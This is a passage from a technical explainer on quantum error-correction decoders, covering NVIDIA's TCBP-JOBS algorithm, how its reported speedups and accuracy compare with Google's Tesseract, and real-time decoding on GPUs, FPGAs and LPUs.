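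Even with TCBP's ranking, basic OSD fails on about one gross-code shot in 12 at this noise level. It relies on a single ordering, and any mistake near the top can make it fail.

### Sixteen orderings

JOBS uses 16 orderings of the faults. The first is TCBP's ranking. To make each of the other 15, JOBS converts TCBP's probabilities back into scores, adds random noise to every score and sorts the faults again.

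The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property here. If two faults have scores that differ by D, the noise reverses their order with probability

1/(1 + e^D).

Faults with equal scores, such as A and B in the earlier example, swap places in half of the orderings on average. A score difference of 1 leads to a swap 27% of the time, so at least one of the 15 noisy orderings almost certainly contains the swap. A difference of 4.6 leads to a swap 1% of the time. JOBS therefore tries many alternatives where TCBP's scores are close and few where they are far apart.

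Calibration therefore matters for the search as well as the ranking. If a fault's probability is too low by a factor of 10 to 100, its score is too high by roughly 2.3 to 4.6. The noise would then rarely move that fault up the list, even if it belonged higher.

Poulin and Chung also used randomness to break ties, but they changed the fault probabilities and ran BP again. JOBS adds its noise after BP has finished, so it needs only one BP run per syndrome. JOBS generates the noise from the syndrome, so the same syndrome always leads to the same 16 orderings and the same answer.

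JOBS saves time by considering only the first 8K* faults in each ordering, with K* taken from TCBP's original ranking. At the gross code's median K* of 528, this window contains 4,224 of the 67,752 faults. If the faults were ranked by BP's final scores instead, the median window would contain 7,088, so TCBP reduces the computation needed for the search as well as making it more accurate.

The noise can push a necessary fault out of the window. If the remaining faults can't reproduce the syndrome, JOBS discards that ordering. JOBS never discards TCBP's original ranking, so it always has at least one valid correction to return.

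### Moving from one correction to another

For each remaining ordering, JOBS applies OSD within the window. Gaussian elimination goes down the ordering and selects a set of faults, the basis, that can reproduce the syndrome in exactly one way. This gives a first correction, which assumes that none of the other faults in the window, the "free" faults, occurred.

JOBS then tries to improve this correction with moves that leave the syndrome unchanged. Each move switches one free fault on or off, along with the basis faults needed to cancel its effect on the checks.

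The three-bit code has one such move. Suppose that only the first check fails, and that bit 1 has a 0.1% chance of flipping while the other two have a 10% chance. If the ordering starts with bits 1 and 2, they form the basis and the first correction is (1, 0, 0), a flip of bit 1. Bit 3 is free. Switching it on changes the second check, and switching bits 1 and 2 as well cancels that change. The move is therefore (1, 1, 1), and adding it to the first correction gives

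(1, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 1),

since 1 + 1 = 0. Both corrections produce the same syndrome, but the first has a cost of 6.9 and the second has a cost of 4.4. The move has found the better explanation.

Large codes have far more moves. The gross-code model has 1,728 detectors, so a basis contains at most 1,728 faults, and a window of 4,224 faults leaves at least 2,496 of them free. Trying every combination of moves is therefore infeasible.

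JOBS uses a beam search, which follows a limited number of candidates at a time. It tries every move from the first correction and keeps the 32 results with the lowest cost. It then does the same from each of those 32, again keeping the best 32, and continues for up to 40 steps or until eight steps in a row bring no improvement. With 2,496 free faults, each full step compares about 80,000 candidates per ordering, or 1.3 million across all 16.

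The beam search can go through a worse correction to reach a better one. JOBS keeps the 32 best new candidates even if all of them are worse than the best correction so far, and it excludes those it has already visited so that the search doesn't loop. This helps when two moves improve the correction together but each makes it worse alone. The beam search can make up to 40 switches, while the combination sweep in standard OSD stops at two.

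The method suits a GPU because the 16 searches don't depend on each other. The GPU can run them at the same time, even when it has only one syndrome to decode, and in simulations it can process thousands of syndromes together. Easy syndromes also need less computation, since they have smaller windows and their searches stop finding improvements sooner.

### Choosing the winner

JOBS uses TCBP's probabilities to decide where to search. Although these are the better estimates, the last step compares the corrections by their original weights, which come from the fault probabilities before the syndrome is known.

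The reason is that every candidate already fits the syndrome. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault set e after seeing the syndrome s is

P(e | s) = P(e)/P(s)

if e reproduces s, and zero if it doesn't. P(s) is the same for all the candidates, so whichever was most likely beforehand is still most likely afterwards. TCBP's probabilities already take the syndrome into account, and using them here would count the same evidence twice.

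This also limits the damage the neural network can do. A bad estimate from TCBP can keep JOBS from finding the best correction, but it can't make JOBS choose a less likely correction over a more likely one it has found. The original fault probabilities must still be accurate, and on real hardware someone has to measure or learn them, which TCBP can also help with.

### Another way to use a beam

The decoder by Ye and colleagues is also a beam search guided by BP, but it searches among partial answers. It picks the fault for which BP's estimate is least certain and creates two branches, one in which the fault occurred and one in which it didn't. It runs BP again on each branch with that choice held fixed, then branches again on the next uncertain fault. When there are too many branches, it keeps those in which BP's estimates for the remaining faults seem most certain.

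Ye and colleagues find uncertain faults by adding up each fault's scores over all the rounds and looking for totals close to zero. They use the total because a fault whose score keeps swinging can have a final score that looks misleadingly certain. In the example with A and B, five scores of −4.6 and five of 4.6 add up to zero, so the decoder would branch on one of these two faults first. Once it assumes that A did or did not happen, BP can work out B immediately. Both decoders use the history of the scores, but Ye and colleagues use a fixed formula where TCBP uses a trained network.

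In their approach, BP can correct itself during the search, unlike in JOBS, but it may need many more runs. With a beam of 32 branches and ten rounds of branching, a difficult syndrome can take up to 382 BP runs after the first. Some branches may never produce a valid correction, whereas every candidate in JOBS is valid from the start.

### What the search can miss

JOBS is not guaranteed to find the most likely fault set. That set may include a fault outside all 16 windows, or the search may stop a few steps too early, and the decoder cannot detect either problem. Tesseract is guaranteed to find the most likely set when it runs without its shortcuts.

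Like most practical decoders, JOBS ignores classes, so it can give the wrong logical result even when it finds the most likely fault set.

Some JOBS failures are avoidable. In the standard circuit for the gross code, an undetected logical error requires at least ten faults, so an ideal decoder would correct any four. Howe and colleagues examined 3,840 failures from simulations at a very low noise level of 0.02% and found two with four faults and 16 with five. Tesseract corrected all 18. JOBS also corrected them when run with 64 orderings instead of 16, which more than doubled the computing time. These few cases don't show that 64 orderings are always enough. Failures with so few faults matter most at low noise, where larger groups of faults become very rare.

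It is also unclear how much TCBP contributes to the complete decoder. The ranking test used basic OSD, and a search through 16 orderings might make up for a poor ranking. Discussing a later experiment on preparing the special states for T gates, Howe and colleagues said that isolating TCBP's contribution would require a further test. They used nearly the same settings throughout the paper and left open how many rounds of BP the network needs, how best to train it, and how to choose the search settings for a new code.

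## What the 13,000-fold speedup measures

NVIDIA's claim that TCBP-JOBS decodes up to 13,000 times faster comes from a comparison with one decoder, Google's Tesseract, in the slowest of the settings that NVIDIA tried. The figure applies to the gross code and its relatives at 0.2% noise, with one simulated shot decoded at a time. Press reports described the comparison more broadly: dpa-AFX wrote that it was with "existing leading algorithms", and Rojas that it was with "existing methods".

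### One shot at a time

Howe and colleagues ran both decoders on the same 2,000 shots for each of four codes. They used NVIDIA's GB200 hardware, which combines GPUs with a 72-core CPU called Grace. TCBP-JOBS used a whole GPU, while Tesseract used one CPU core.

| Data qubits in the code | Tesseract, average per shot | TCBP-JOBS, average per shot | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 7.5 s | 1.23 ms | 6,100 |
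| 90 | 19.4 s | 1.91 ms | 10,100 |
| 108 | 31.5 s | 2.36 ms | 13,300 |
| 144 (gross code) | 53.5 s | 4.09 ms | 13,100 |

The timing was fair to Tesseract in that it corrected for the load on the machine. Every core was busy when the team ran the 2,000 shots, which makes Tesseract 1.1 to 3.8 times slower. The team therefore repeated 30 shots per code (160 for the gross code) on an otherwise idle machine and scaled Tesseract's times down to match. Google's published times would have given up to an 18,900-fold speedup, but Google didn't record what hardware it used.

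The choice of setting makes a large difference. Tesseract has a short-beam setting and a long-beam one, which searches more widely and so takes longer but misses less. Either can use error sparsification, a shortcut that speeds up the search. For the gross code at 0.2% noise, the results are:

| Tesseract setting | Speedup of TCBP-JOBS | Tesseract's logical errors, relative to TCBP-JOBS |
|---|---|---|
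| Short beam, sparsified | 486 | 4.5 times as many |
| Long beam, sparsified | at most 1,900 | 2.0 times as many |
| Long beam, unsparsified | 13,100 | 1.6 times as many |

The slowest setting is worth including because it comes closest to matching the accuracy of TCBP-JOBS. But turning off sparsification makes Tesseract at least about seven times slower and, on these figures, removes only about a fifth of its errors. Even that gain is uncertain, because the middle row is based on just 22 Tesseract failures.

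### From 12 weeks to 45 minutes

NVIDIA's other headline figure comes from a test of bulk decoding, which is what researchers need when they compare codes. Google had published Tesseract results for 28 circuits at 0.2% noise, covering surface codes, color codes and the gross family. The 24.2 million shots took 130,257 hours of computing on single CPU threads, again with the unsparsified long beam. Howe and colleagues decoded the same number of shots in 44.8 minutes on one GPU. Spread perfectly over a 64-core server, Tesseract's work would take

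130,257 / 64 ≈ 2,035 hours,

or about 12 weeks. That makes TCBP-JOBS about 2,700 times faster. Against a single thread, the same data would give a speedup of 174,000, so the number means little unless the size of the CPU comes with it.

The gain also depends on the code:

| Codes | Tesseract, 64 cores | TCBP-JOBS, one GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface codes | 6.0 hours | 5.8 minutes | 62 |
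| Color codes | 11.9 days | 8.3 minutes | 2,060 |
| Gross family | 10.4 weeks | 31 minutes | 3,400 |

The gross family accounts for most of the 12 weeks, so the overall speedup mostly reflects those codes. Researchers studying surface codes should expect a speedup closer to 62-fold.

Google's data file doesn't record the processor or the version of Tesseract. For the gross family, Google's times are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those on an idle Grace machine, so a modern CPU might finish sooner. Many processors also run two threads on each core, so a thread may not represent a whole core. If both corrections applied in full, the speedup would still be above 700.

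### One chip against another

Decoding one shot at a time leaves much of a GPU and 71 of the 72 CPU cores idle. A fairer test keeps both chips busy and counts the shots each decodes per second. On the gross code, large batches cut the GPU's time per shot from about 4 milliseconds to 0.4, a tenfold gain. Using all 72 cores can increase the CPU's throughput up to 72-fold.

Howe and colleagues ran this test with sparsified Tesseract on a full Grace CPU and TCBP-JOBS on one GPU. The GPU was between 2.6 and 1,400 times faster. The smallest gain was on surface codes at 0.1% noise, and the largest gains were on color codes and the gross family against Tesseract's long beam.

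Noise has a strong effect too. These are the speedups over sparsified Tesseract for single shots, with one CPU core against a whole GPU, averaged over four sizes of each code:

| Codes and Tesseract setting | 0.1% noise | 0.2% noise | 0.4% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, short beam | 10 | 18 | 81 |
| Color, short beam | 54 | 251 | 660 |
| Gross family, short beam | 71 | 376 | 1,300 |
| Surface, long beam | not tested | 30 | 270 |
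| Color, long beam | not tested | 866 | 3,312 |
| Gross family, long beam | not tested | 1,357 | 6,275 |

More noise causes more faults per shot, and the number of fault sets Tesseract may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of faults. JOBS has a fixed limit on its search, so its running time grows much more slowly.

The team summarizes these results as a speedup of 10 to 7,400 times. The lower number is an average, while the upper one comes from a single code at 0.4% noise. At that noise level, TCBP-JOBS fails on about 6.5% of gross-code shots, far too many for a useful computer. The largest speedups therefore occur at noise levels that designers want to avoid.

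Some of the gain comes from the GPU rather than the algorithm. Alice & Bob made a decoding job about nine times faster, cutting it from 18 hours to just under two, by moving it from a 16-core CPU to an NVIDIA GH200 with no loss of accuracy, according to Quantum Computing Report. NVIDIA's *What Is Quantum Error Correction?* gives a GPU speedup of 29 to 35 times for BP with OSD on single shots. If gains of this size are typical, hardware could explain the whole 2.6-fold advantage on surface codes but only a small part of the 1,400-fold one. Running TCBP-JOBS on a CPU would show how much the algorithm contributes, but Howe and colleagues timed it only on GPUs.

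A laboratory deciding what to buy would care about the cost per decoded shot. To calculate it, the laboratory would need the hourly price of each system, including the CPU that every GPU needs, and would have to compare settings with similar accuracy. If the GPU system cost ten times as much per hour as the CPU system, each shot would be 140 times cheaper on the GPU at a speedup of 1,400, but nearly four times as expensive at a speedup of 2.6. Energy per shot can be compared the same way, using the power each system draws while decoding instead of its price. Howe and colleagues did not report prices or power.

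### Accuracy on the same shots

The speedups matter only if TCBP-JOBS is accurate. The main test used 72 simulated circuits, one for each combination of 12 codes, two kinds of stored state and three noise levels (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%). The noise model, SI1000, approximates the noise in superconducting hardware and sets the error rates of all operations from a single number.

Both decoders received identical shots, so the team could compare them using only the shots where one succeeded and the other failed. On the gross code at 0.2% noise, only short-beam Tesseract failed on 40 shots, and only TCBP-JOBS failed on one. If the decoders were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 26 billion trials.

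Pooling the two kinds of stored state gives 36 comparisons between TCBP-JOBS and the sparsified short beam. TCBP-JOBS was significantly more accurate in 17 and significantly less accurate in one, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. The decoders were about equally accurate on codes with distances up to 9. At 0.2% and 0.4% noise, TCBP-JOBS was more accurate on larger codes. Its biggest advantage was on the gross code at 0.2%, where it failed 11 times and Tesseract failed 50 times.

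Tesseract failed less often than TCBP-JOBS on the 108-qubit relative of the gross code at 0.1% noise, where 32 shots failed only with TCBP-JOBS and 13 failed only with Tesseract. With 36 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so this result is weak evidence by itself. On the gross code at the same noise level, TCBP-JOBS had 55 failures and Tesseract had 53 in about 220 million shots.

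The sparsified long beam came closer to TCBP-JOBS's accuracy but still failed more often. Across all the codes, it failed on 563 shots at 0.2% noise and 1,005 at 0.4%, compared with 478 and 811 for TCBP-JOBS. The team did not run this comparison in full at 0.1%, the noise level closest to what hardware designers are aiming for.

In the 24.2-million-shot benchmark, where Tesseract ran without sparsification, TCBP-JOBS and Tesseract had almost the same average accuracy. TCBP-JOBS did better on the gross code, with 92 failures against Tesseract's 144, but worse on a distance-9 color code, with 3,079 against 2,762. The color-code difference is about four standard errors, so Tesseract's advantage there is probably real.

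Tesseract is designed to find the most likely fault set, but in these tests it used shortcuts that shorten its search. That is why TCBP-JOBS can beat it, and the 4.5-fold advantage doesn't mean that TCBP-JOBS is better than an exact search.

### Unknown noise and doubtful shots

In these tests, both decoders were given the exact probability of every fault. On a real machine, the probabilities are estimates, which go out of date as the hardware drifts. When Howe and colleagues simulated the gross code at 0.2% noise and had TCBP-JOBS treat every fault as equally likely, it made 24 to 27 times as many logical errors as with the true probabilities.

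TCBP can learn better fault probabilities from recorded syndromes. It estimates how often each fault occurred in the recorded data and in data simulated with the current probabilities. It then raises a fault's probability if the fault seems more common in the recorded data, and lowers it if the fault seems less common. After 15 minutes on one GPU, the logical error rate was within 2–3% of the rate with the true probabilities. After 10 seconds, it was within a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. However, the recorded data in this test came from a simulation with the same list of possible faults. Real hardware may have kinds of noise that the list leaves out.

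JOBS can also report how doubtful an answer is. It compares the lowest-weight corrections it found in the two best logical classes, and a small difference in weight means the choice was close. Discarding the most doubtful 1% of gross-code shots at 0.2% noise reduced the logical error rate about 28-fold. Discarding shots is useful when they can easily be repeated, but in a long computation it means starting again.

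Preparing the special states for T gates is a natural use for TCBP-JOBS, because a factory can discard a bad state and make another. Howe and colleagues replaced the matching decoder in an existing method, magic-state cultivation, with TCBP-JOBS. This cut one measure of error by a factor of 2.1 in a small version and 4.7 in a larger one, without changing the circuits or rejecting more attempts. The measure covers only one property of the state, so the total error may not fall by as much.

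### Below 0.1% noise

On the gross code, Tesseract is more accurate at the three lowest noise levels in the study (0.05%, 0.02% and 0.01%), even with the less accurate of its two settings, the short beam. The paper's abstract includes this result, but the abstract by Howe and colleagues on NVIDIA's website omits both the result and the noise range in which the two decoders are comparable.

At 0.01% noise, TCBP-JOBS fails about once in 10¹² shots, so simply counting failures is impractical. Observing 100 of them would take about 10¹⁴ shots, or nearly 600 years on a server with four GPUs.

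Howe and colleagues used rare-event splitting, a method that Sergey Bravyi and Alexander Vargo published in 2013. It starts at a noise level where failures are common and works downwards:

1. Simulate 20,000 shots at 0.4% noise and pick 128 fault sets on which the decoder fails.
2. In each set, redraw a random quarter of the 67,752 possible faults, and keep the change only if the decoder still fails. Repeating this a thousand times or more gives a varied sample of failures.
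3. Calculate how much less likely each failing set would be at a slightly lower noise level. The average gives the ratio between the logical error rates at the two levels.
4. Move to the lower level, favouring the sets that have become relatively more likely, and repeat from step 2.

The last stretch, from 0.02% to 0.01%, shows how step 3 works. Halving the noise halves the probability of each fault, so a set of w faults becomes less likely by a factor of 2^w. But it also becomes about 23 times more likely that none of the other possible faults occur. The ratio for each set is therefore about

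23 / 2^w,

which is 0.73 for five faults, 0.09 for eight and 0.006 for twelve. Small fault sets make up more and more of the failures as the noise falls.

Getting from 0.4% to 0.01% takes 12 steps. If each step reduces the logical error rate about eightfold, the rate falls from 6.5% to roughly 10⁻¹². The program works only with fault sets that already cause a failure, so it never has to wait for a rare failure to occur. Each run takes about 2.8 million decoder calls.

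The team compared the method with direct counts at five noise levels between 0.1% and 0.3%. The estimates were 2% to 21% too low, averaging about 8%. Below 0.1%, there is nothing to check the estimates against. By the last step, the 128 sets typically descend from only 22 of the original ones. If the sets miss some type of failure, the estimate will be too low, and repeating the run may not reveal the problem. The figure of 10⁻¹² is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

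As noise falls, the four-fault failures described earlier would eventually widen the gap. At very low noise, the logical error rate is proportional to p^k, where p is the physical error rate and k is the smallest number of faults that can make the decoder fail. An ideal decoder for the gross code has k = 5, so halving the noise cuts its logical error rate 32-fold. With its standard settings, TCBP-JOBS has a k of at most 4, so the same change cuts its rate by at most 16-fold.

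Four-fault failures were rare among those the team examined, but the count may understate how often four faults cause a failure. At that experiment's noise level of 0.02%, a shot contains about six faults on average, most of them harmless. A failure caused by four faults will usually contain a few others too, so it is counted as having more than four.

TCBP-JOBS also loses most of its speed advantage in this work. Its eight runs down to 0.01% noise took just over 32 GPU-hours, while eight short-beam Tesseract runs took about 24 hours on one 144-core CPU. The runs weren't identical, since Tesseract started at 0.2% and skipped the hardest part, but there is no sign of a thousandfold speedup. Splitting gives the GPU only 128 shots at a time, and at low noise Tesseract has far fewer faults to search for.

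### Why low noise matters

Howe and colleagues expect useful quantum algorithms to need logical error rates of 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. At 0.1% noise, the gross code with either decoder fails about once in four million shots, each only 12 rounds long. Designers therefore need quieter hardware, a larger code or both. The team didn't report results for the two-gross code, the obvious larger code for IBM.

Some hardware already has low enough noise for the weakness to matter. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, says it achieved a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.99% in 2025, an error rate of 0.01%. Ye and colleagues at IonQ tested their decoder at 0.05% noise and noted that existing devices have lower noise than that.

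Howe and colleagues suggest trapped ions and neutral atoms as suitable machines for TCBP-JOBS, because their slow operations leave milliseconds for decoding. But the best trapped-ion gates have error rates in the range where Tesseract is more accurate. It's still unclear which decoder would do better on those machines, since SI1000 models the noise in superconducting qubits and ions have a different mix of errors. Running JOBS with more orderings might also close much of the accuracy gap.

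### Other decoders

NVIDIA has released the code for TCBP-JOBS, and most of the test circuits come from Google's public collection, so other groups can check the results. No independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The most useful test would be against fast, accurate decoders rather than Tesseract. The beam search decoder by Ye and colleagues averages 2.3 to 6.7 milliseconds per gross-code shot at 0.1% noise on one laptop processor core, depending on its settings. TCBP-JOBS takes about 0.15 milliseconds per shot at the same noise level when it decodes large batches on a whole GPU. If 72 of those laptop cores shared the work perfectly, they would take 0.03 to 0.09 milliseconds per shot, which is faster than the GPU.

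That estimate suggests that the advantage of TCBP-JOBS over the best CPU decoders could be small, or even nonexistent, at 0.1% noise. It doesn't show that the CPU decoder is better, because the noise models differ and the slowest of those settings makes one-seventh as many errors as BP with OSD, a smaller improvement than Tesseract's. The most accurate version of the CPU decoder needs more computation.

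Several other decoders appeared in 2026. *Chromatic Block-Gibbs p-Bit Decoding of QLDPC Codes* describes one built on p-bits, which switch randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. It compares this decoder with Tesseract and several others on the gross and two-gross codes, but not with TCBP-JOBS, which came out after the paper's release in October.

In *Distilling Knowledge from Search*, Bilgin, Hou and colleagues (2026) replace BP's fixed formulas with a neural network and use it to guide a beam search. They then train the next version of the network on the searches that succeeded. They compare their decoder with Relay-BP, an IBM decoder that chains several BP runs, each of which keeps some memory of earlier rounds. On their largest code, which stores 4,612 logical qubits, the new decoder made fewer logical errors than Relay-BP and decoded about 20 times as many shots per second.

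NVIDIA does not always use TCBP-JOBS. Its December tests on Groq chips used a modified Relay-BP for codes like the gross code, according to iXBT's *Nvidia заявила, что Groq 3 LPX ускоряет декодирование ошибок квантовых компьютеров* (2026).

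## Decoding while the quantum computer runs

The speed tests described so far were offline. Researchers simulated the shots first and decoded them afterwards, so a slow decoder only delayed the results. A decoder that runs during a computation must meet deadlines, and if it keeps missing them, the computation stalls.

Most corrections aren't urgent, because when the decoder finds a flip, the control system can record it and reinterpret later measurements without doing anything to the qubits. But for a T gate, the machine must wait for the decoder. The measurement that brings in the special state determines whether the machine has to apply another gate before going on, and physical errors can change the result.

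### Throughput, latency and reaction time

Throughput is the number of rounds of checks a decoder can process per second. Latency is the time the decoder takes to answer once it has the data. Reaction time is the whole delay between a logical measurement and the operation that depends on it, so it also includes reading out the qubits, sending the data and starting the next gate.

A decoder can have high throughput and very poor latency. In their bulk benchmark, Howe and colleagues got their tenfold saving per gross-code shot by sending the GPU 16,384 shots at a time, but no answers came back until the whole batch finished, more than six seconds after it started.

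A decoder can also keep up with the quantum computer when its response time is much longer than a measurement round. Google's software decoder for a distance-5 surface code took 63 microseconds on average to respond, while the machine produced a new round about every 1.1 microseconds. The decoder still processed the stream without falling behind, according to Qing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Accurate qLDPC decoding under real-time constraints*.

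A decoder that falls behind the machine is much worse than one that keeps up but answers late. Errors keep occurring while the machine waits, so it has to keep running checks, and the decoder must process the new data before the next T gate. Suppose that 12 microseconds of checks take 13.2 microseconds to decode, which is only 10% too long. During that wait the machine produces 13.2 microseconds of new checks, which take 14.5 microseconds to decode. Each wait is 1.1 times as long as the one before, and this compounding delay is called the backlog problem. The 100th wait lasts a sixth of a second, the 200th lasts 38 minutes and the 300th lasts a year.

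### TCBP-JOBS on a superconducting machine

IBM expects a round of checks on the gross code to take about one microsecond, so 12 rounds take 12 microseconds. At 0.2% noise, TCBP-JOBS takes 4.08 milliseconds on average to decode those 12 rounds, about 340 times as long as they take to run. With one GPU, the first T gate would wait 4 milliseconds, the second 1.4 seconds, the third nearly eight minutes and the fourth almost two days.

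More GPUs could fix the throughput. If 340 of them took turns decoding blocks of 12 rounds, they could keep up with one gross-code module, though in practice the blocks have to overlap, which adds work. The 19 modules that Starling needs would take about 6,500 GPUs. Even then, every T gate would wait at least 4 milliseconds. At that rate, the 23 billion T gates of the viscosity calculation would take nearly three years in sequence, compared with the nine days estimated earlier.

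Waiting also causes errors, as Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors*. A logical qubit risks an error in every round it spends idle, so the risk grows in proportion to the reaction time. At 0.1% physical noise, a gross-code module has about 1.6 logical errors per billion rounds. A 4-millisecond wait lasts 4,000 rounds and adds an error probability of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, over 600 times the 10⁻⁸ per operation that the Department of Energy had in mind. Estimates for superconducting machines often assume a reaction time of 10 microseconds, which would add only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

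On IBM's chips, TCBP-JOBS is useful for comparing codes and analysing recorded data, but it is far too slow to guide a computation. To correct errors in real time, as Rojas described, the Fermilab platform would need another decoder.

### Slower machines and the logical-surgery test

Howe and colleagues claim real-time decoding for trapped ions and neutral atoms, where a round takes milliseconds. At one millisecond per round, 12 rounds take 12 milliseconds, about three times as long as TCBP-JOBS needs on average to decode them. The slowest 1% of gross-code shots took 16 milliseconds or more to decode, so the decoder would sometimes fall behind, but it would have time to catch up.

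Those figures are for storage, so to test a computation, the team simulated a joint measurement of two logical qubits in one gross-code block. The method, lattice surgery, temporarily merges the two logical qubits by adding 50 data qubits and 24 checks, and the checks together give the joint result. The simulated machine held the merged code for 12 rounds and then returned to the original code for one more, using 383 physical qubits in all. A shot counted as a failure if the decoder got the measurement or any of the 12 stored logical values wrong.

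Every decoder received the same 100,000 shots at each noise level:

| Decoder | Failures, 0.1% noise | Mean time | Failures, 0.2% noise | Mean time | Time exceeded by the slowest 1%, 0.2% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCBP-JOBS | 0 | 3.95 ms | 27 | 13.5 ms | 42.9 ms |
| Tesseract, two passes, long beam | 0 | 420 ms | 41 | 10.2 s | 50.5 s |
| Relay-BP on a GPU | 18 | 1.84 ms | 2,753 | 23.3 ms | 239 ms |

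The difference in speed is clear, but the difference between 27 and 41 failures may be due to chance. In a longer run at 0.1% noise, TCBP-JOBS and Tesseract failed 10 times each in 6.3 million shots. Relay-BP, IBM's fast decoder, usually answered sooner than TCBP-JOBS, but at 0.2% noise it failed about 100 times as often and had a longer mean time because hard syndromes took it so long. Howe and colleagues counted every shot on which Relay-BP found no valid correction as a failure. A real system could pass those shots to a slower decoder, and they suggest using TCBP-JOBS.

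At 0.2% noise, a decoding time of 13.5 milliseconds is slightly too slow for a machine with one-millisecond rounds, since the 13 rounds take 13 milliseconds. The decoder would be fast enough if rounds took two milliseconds or more, or if the noise were 0.1%. These times cover only the call to the decoder. Howe and colleagues have not yet connected it to a control system, so they have not measured the reaction time.

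Other GPU decoders work on a similar timescale. The 2026 review *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* sets a target of one millisecond per round for codes of the gross family. BP with basic OSD met this target on an older NVIDIA GPU, the A100, for codes up to the two-gross code. According to the review, a good average decoding time is not enough when data arrive continuously.

A less powerful GPU can be the better choice for decoding. In *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs*, Markidis, Pennati and Peng (2026) ran Relay-BP with OSD on a smaller relative of the gross code. The RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card, reached 91% of the best throughput achieved by NVIDIA's data-center GH200, and its typical response was 8.9 times faster.

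Some ion-trap computers may not need a GPU for decoding. In *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026) of IonQ simulated machines with up to 408 logical qubits and 11,680 physical ones. They did all the decoding, including that for the T-gate factories, on the processor of a MacBook Pro.

Each block of qubits has two decoders. One processes five rounds at a time and keeps an accurate record of the errors. The other starts only when the machine measures a logical qubit, and processes just two rounds to finish sooner. This faster decoder is less accurate, but the machine repeats each measurement until the result is reliable, so a few extra mistakes do little harm.

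If the first decoder has a backlog when a measurement is due, the whole machine runs extra rounds until the decoder catches up. Ye and colleagues call the resulting increase in running time "stretch". It stayed below 0.3% at a physical error rate of 0.01% and below 12% at 0.05%, with rounds of one millisecond for 102 logical qubits and five milliseconds for 408. These results seriously challenge the case for GPUs on ion traps, at least at low noise, but they don't settle it, because IonQ's blocks hold only six logical qubits each and the gross code is harder to decode. TCBP-JOBS may be worth its extra hardware on larger codes or noisier machines.

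### Decoders built for microseconds

IBM's own approach for superconducting machines is to run Relay-BP on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Maurer, Bühler and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype in *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs*. They argue that GPUs lose time moving data and starting programs, which matters when only a few microseconds are available.

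The decoder gives each check and each possible fault its own small circuit. Wires between the circuits carry the numbers that belief propagation (BP) passes back and forth, so all the checks can update at once, followed by all the faults. One full iteration takes 24 nanoseconds. At 0.1% noise, the decoder needs about 20 iterations on average, so it processes 12 rounds in about 480 nanoseconds, 25 times faster than they arrive.

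Decoding this fast takes a lot of hardware. Maurer and colleagues store each number in only four bits plus a sign, which did not noticeably reduce accuracy in their tests, and decode bit flips and phase flips separately. Even so, the circuit for one kind of flip uses 52% of the logic on one of AMD's largest FPGAs, so a complete decoder for one module would probably need two of these chips. Decoding the two kinds of flip separately also discards the information in errors that cause both.

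The decoder works on a sliding window of 12 rounds. It commits to its corrections for the oldest rounds, then moves forward and decodes the rest again with newer data. If it commits to eight rounds at a time, it has eight microseconds per window, enough for about 333 iterations. Most syndromes need far fewer, which leaves time for difficult ones. *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory* (2025), the paper that introduced Relay-BP, notes that a low average decoding time is enough to avoid a backlog while storing quantum information. A T gate has a stricter requirement, because the machine has to wait for that particular result, however long it takes.

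IBM tested the FPGA with simulated syndromes that arrived every microsecond over the same kind of serial links a control system would use. This is good evidence that the hardware can keep up with stored gross-code qubits. Maurer and colleagues had not yet tried it on data from a real processor or extended it to logical operations. The surgery test suggests that accuracy could become a problem for logical operations, although Howe and colleagues used a different version of Relay-BP. IBM has also used AI agents to design a faster decoder chip.

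Qing and colleagues use a decoder called SCOPE for the difficult syndromes. If a first BP run fails, SCOPE starts four more in parallel, each with slightly different random changes to its starting scores. If a run appears stuck, for example because a few faults stay uncertain while confidence in the rest keeps growing, SCOPE restarts it with new random changes. If all four run out of time, it switches to OSD. In simulations of the gross code at 0.1% noise, SCOPE made about one logical error in two billion rounds.

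In a simulation of the hardware, one iteration took 16 nanoseconds and an answer took 174 nanoseconds on average, even at 0.5% noise. But the simulated circuit had two parallel runs instead of four, and the main accuracy tests covered only two rounds of checks at a time. IBM's tests covered 12 rounds, so neither the speed nor the accuracy is directly comparable with IBM's results.

FPGA decoders for the surface code are more advanced because that code is simpler to decode. One, Helios, can decode a distance-21 surface code in under 250 nanoseconds, according to *Network-Integrated Decoding System for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Lattice Surgery* (2025). It uses union-find, which is slightly less accurate than matching. *A Scalable Open-Source QEC System with Sub-Microsecond Decoding-Feedback Latency* (2026) builds Helios into a control system and estimates that decoding and feedback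 together would take less than a microsecond for up to 881 qubits, the size of a single distance-21 logical qubit.

NVIDIA is trying its Groq chips, called language processing units (LPUs), for decoding. One rack, the Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 of them. Each LPU keeps its data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, and the compiler fixes the timing of every step before the program starts. This makes the running time predictable, which helps with the rare slow decoding results that delay T gates.

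NVIDIA says real-time decoding requires a response within about 10 microseconds. For surface codes, its LPU decoder was more than 10 times faster than PyMatching, a standard matching program, on a CPU. For the gross code, Relay-BP's latency on LPUs was less than a hundredth of its latency on a GPU. NVIDIA reports that each iteration was 14 times faster than on FPGAs. This comparison is probably with a slower FPGA design than IBM's, which takes 24 nanoseconds per iteration, since a 14-fold speedup over IBM's design would mean 1.7 nanoseconds per iteration, less than three cycles of the LPU's clock.

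These results make LPUs the most plausible NVIDIA hardware for decoding on a superconducting machine. However, the Fermilab announcement covers DGX B200 servers, which contain GPUs, and IBM did not mention LPUs.

### NVQLink

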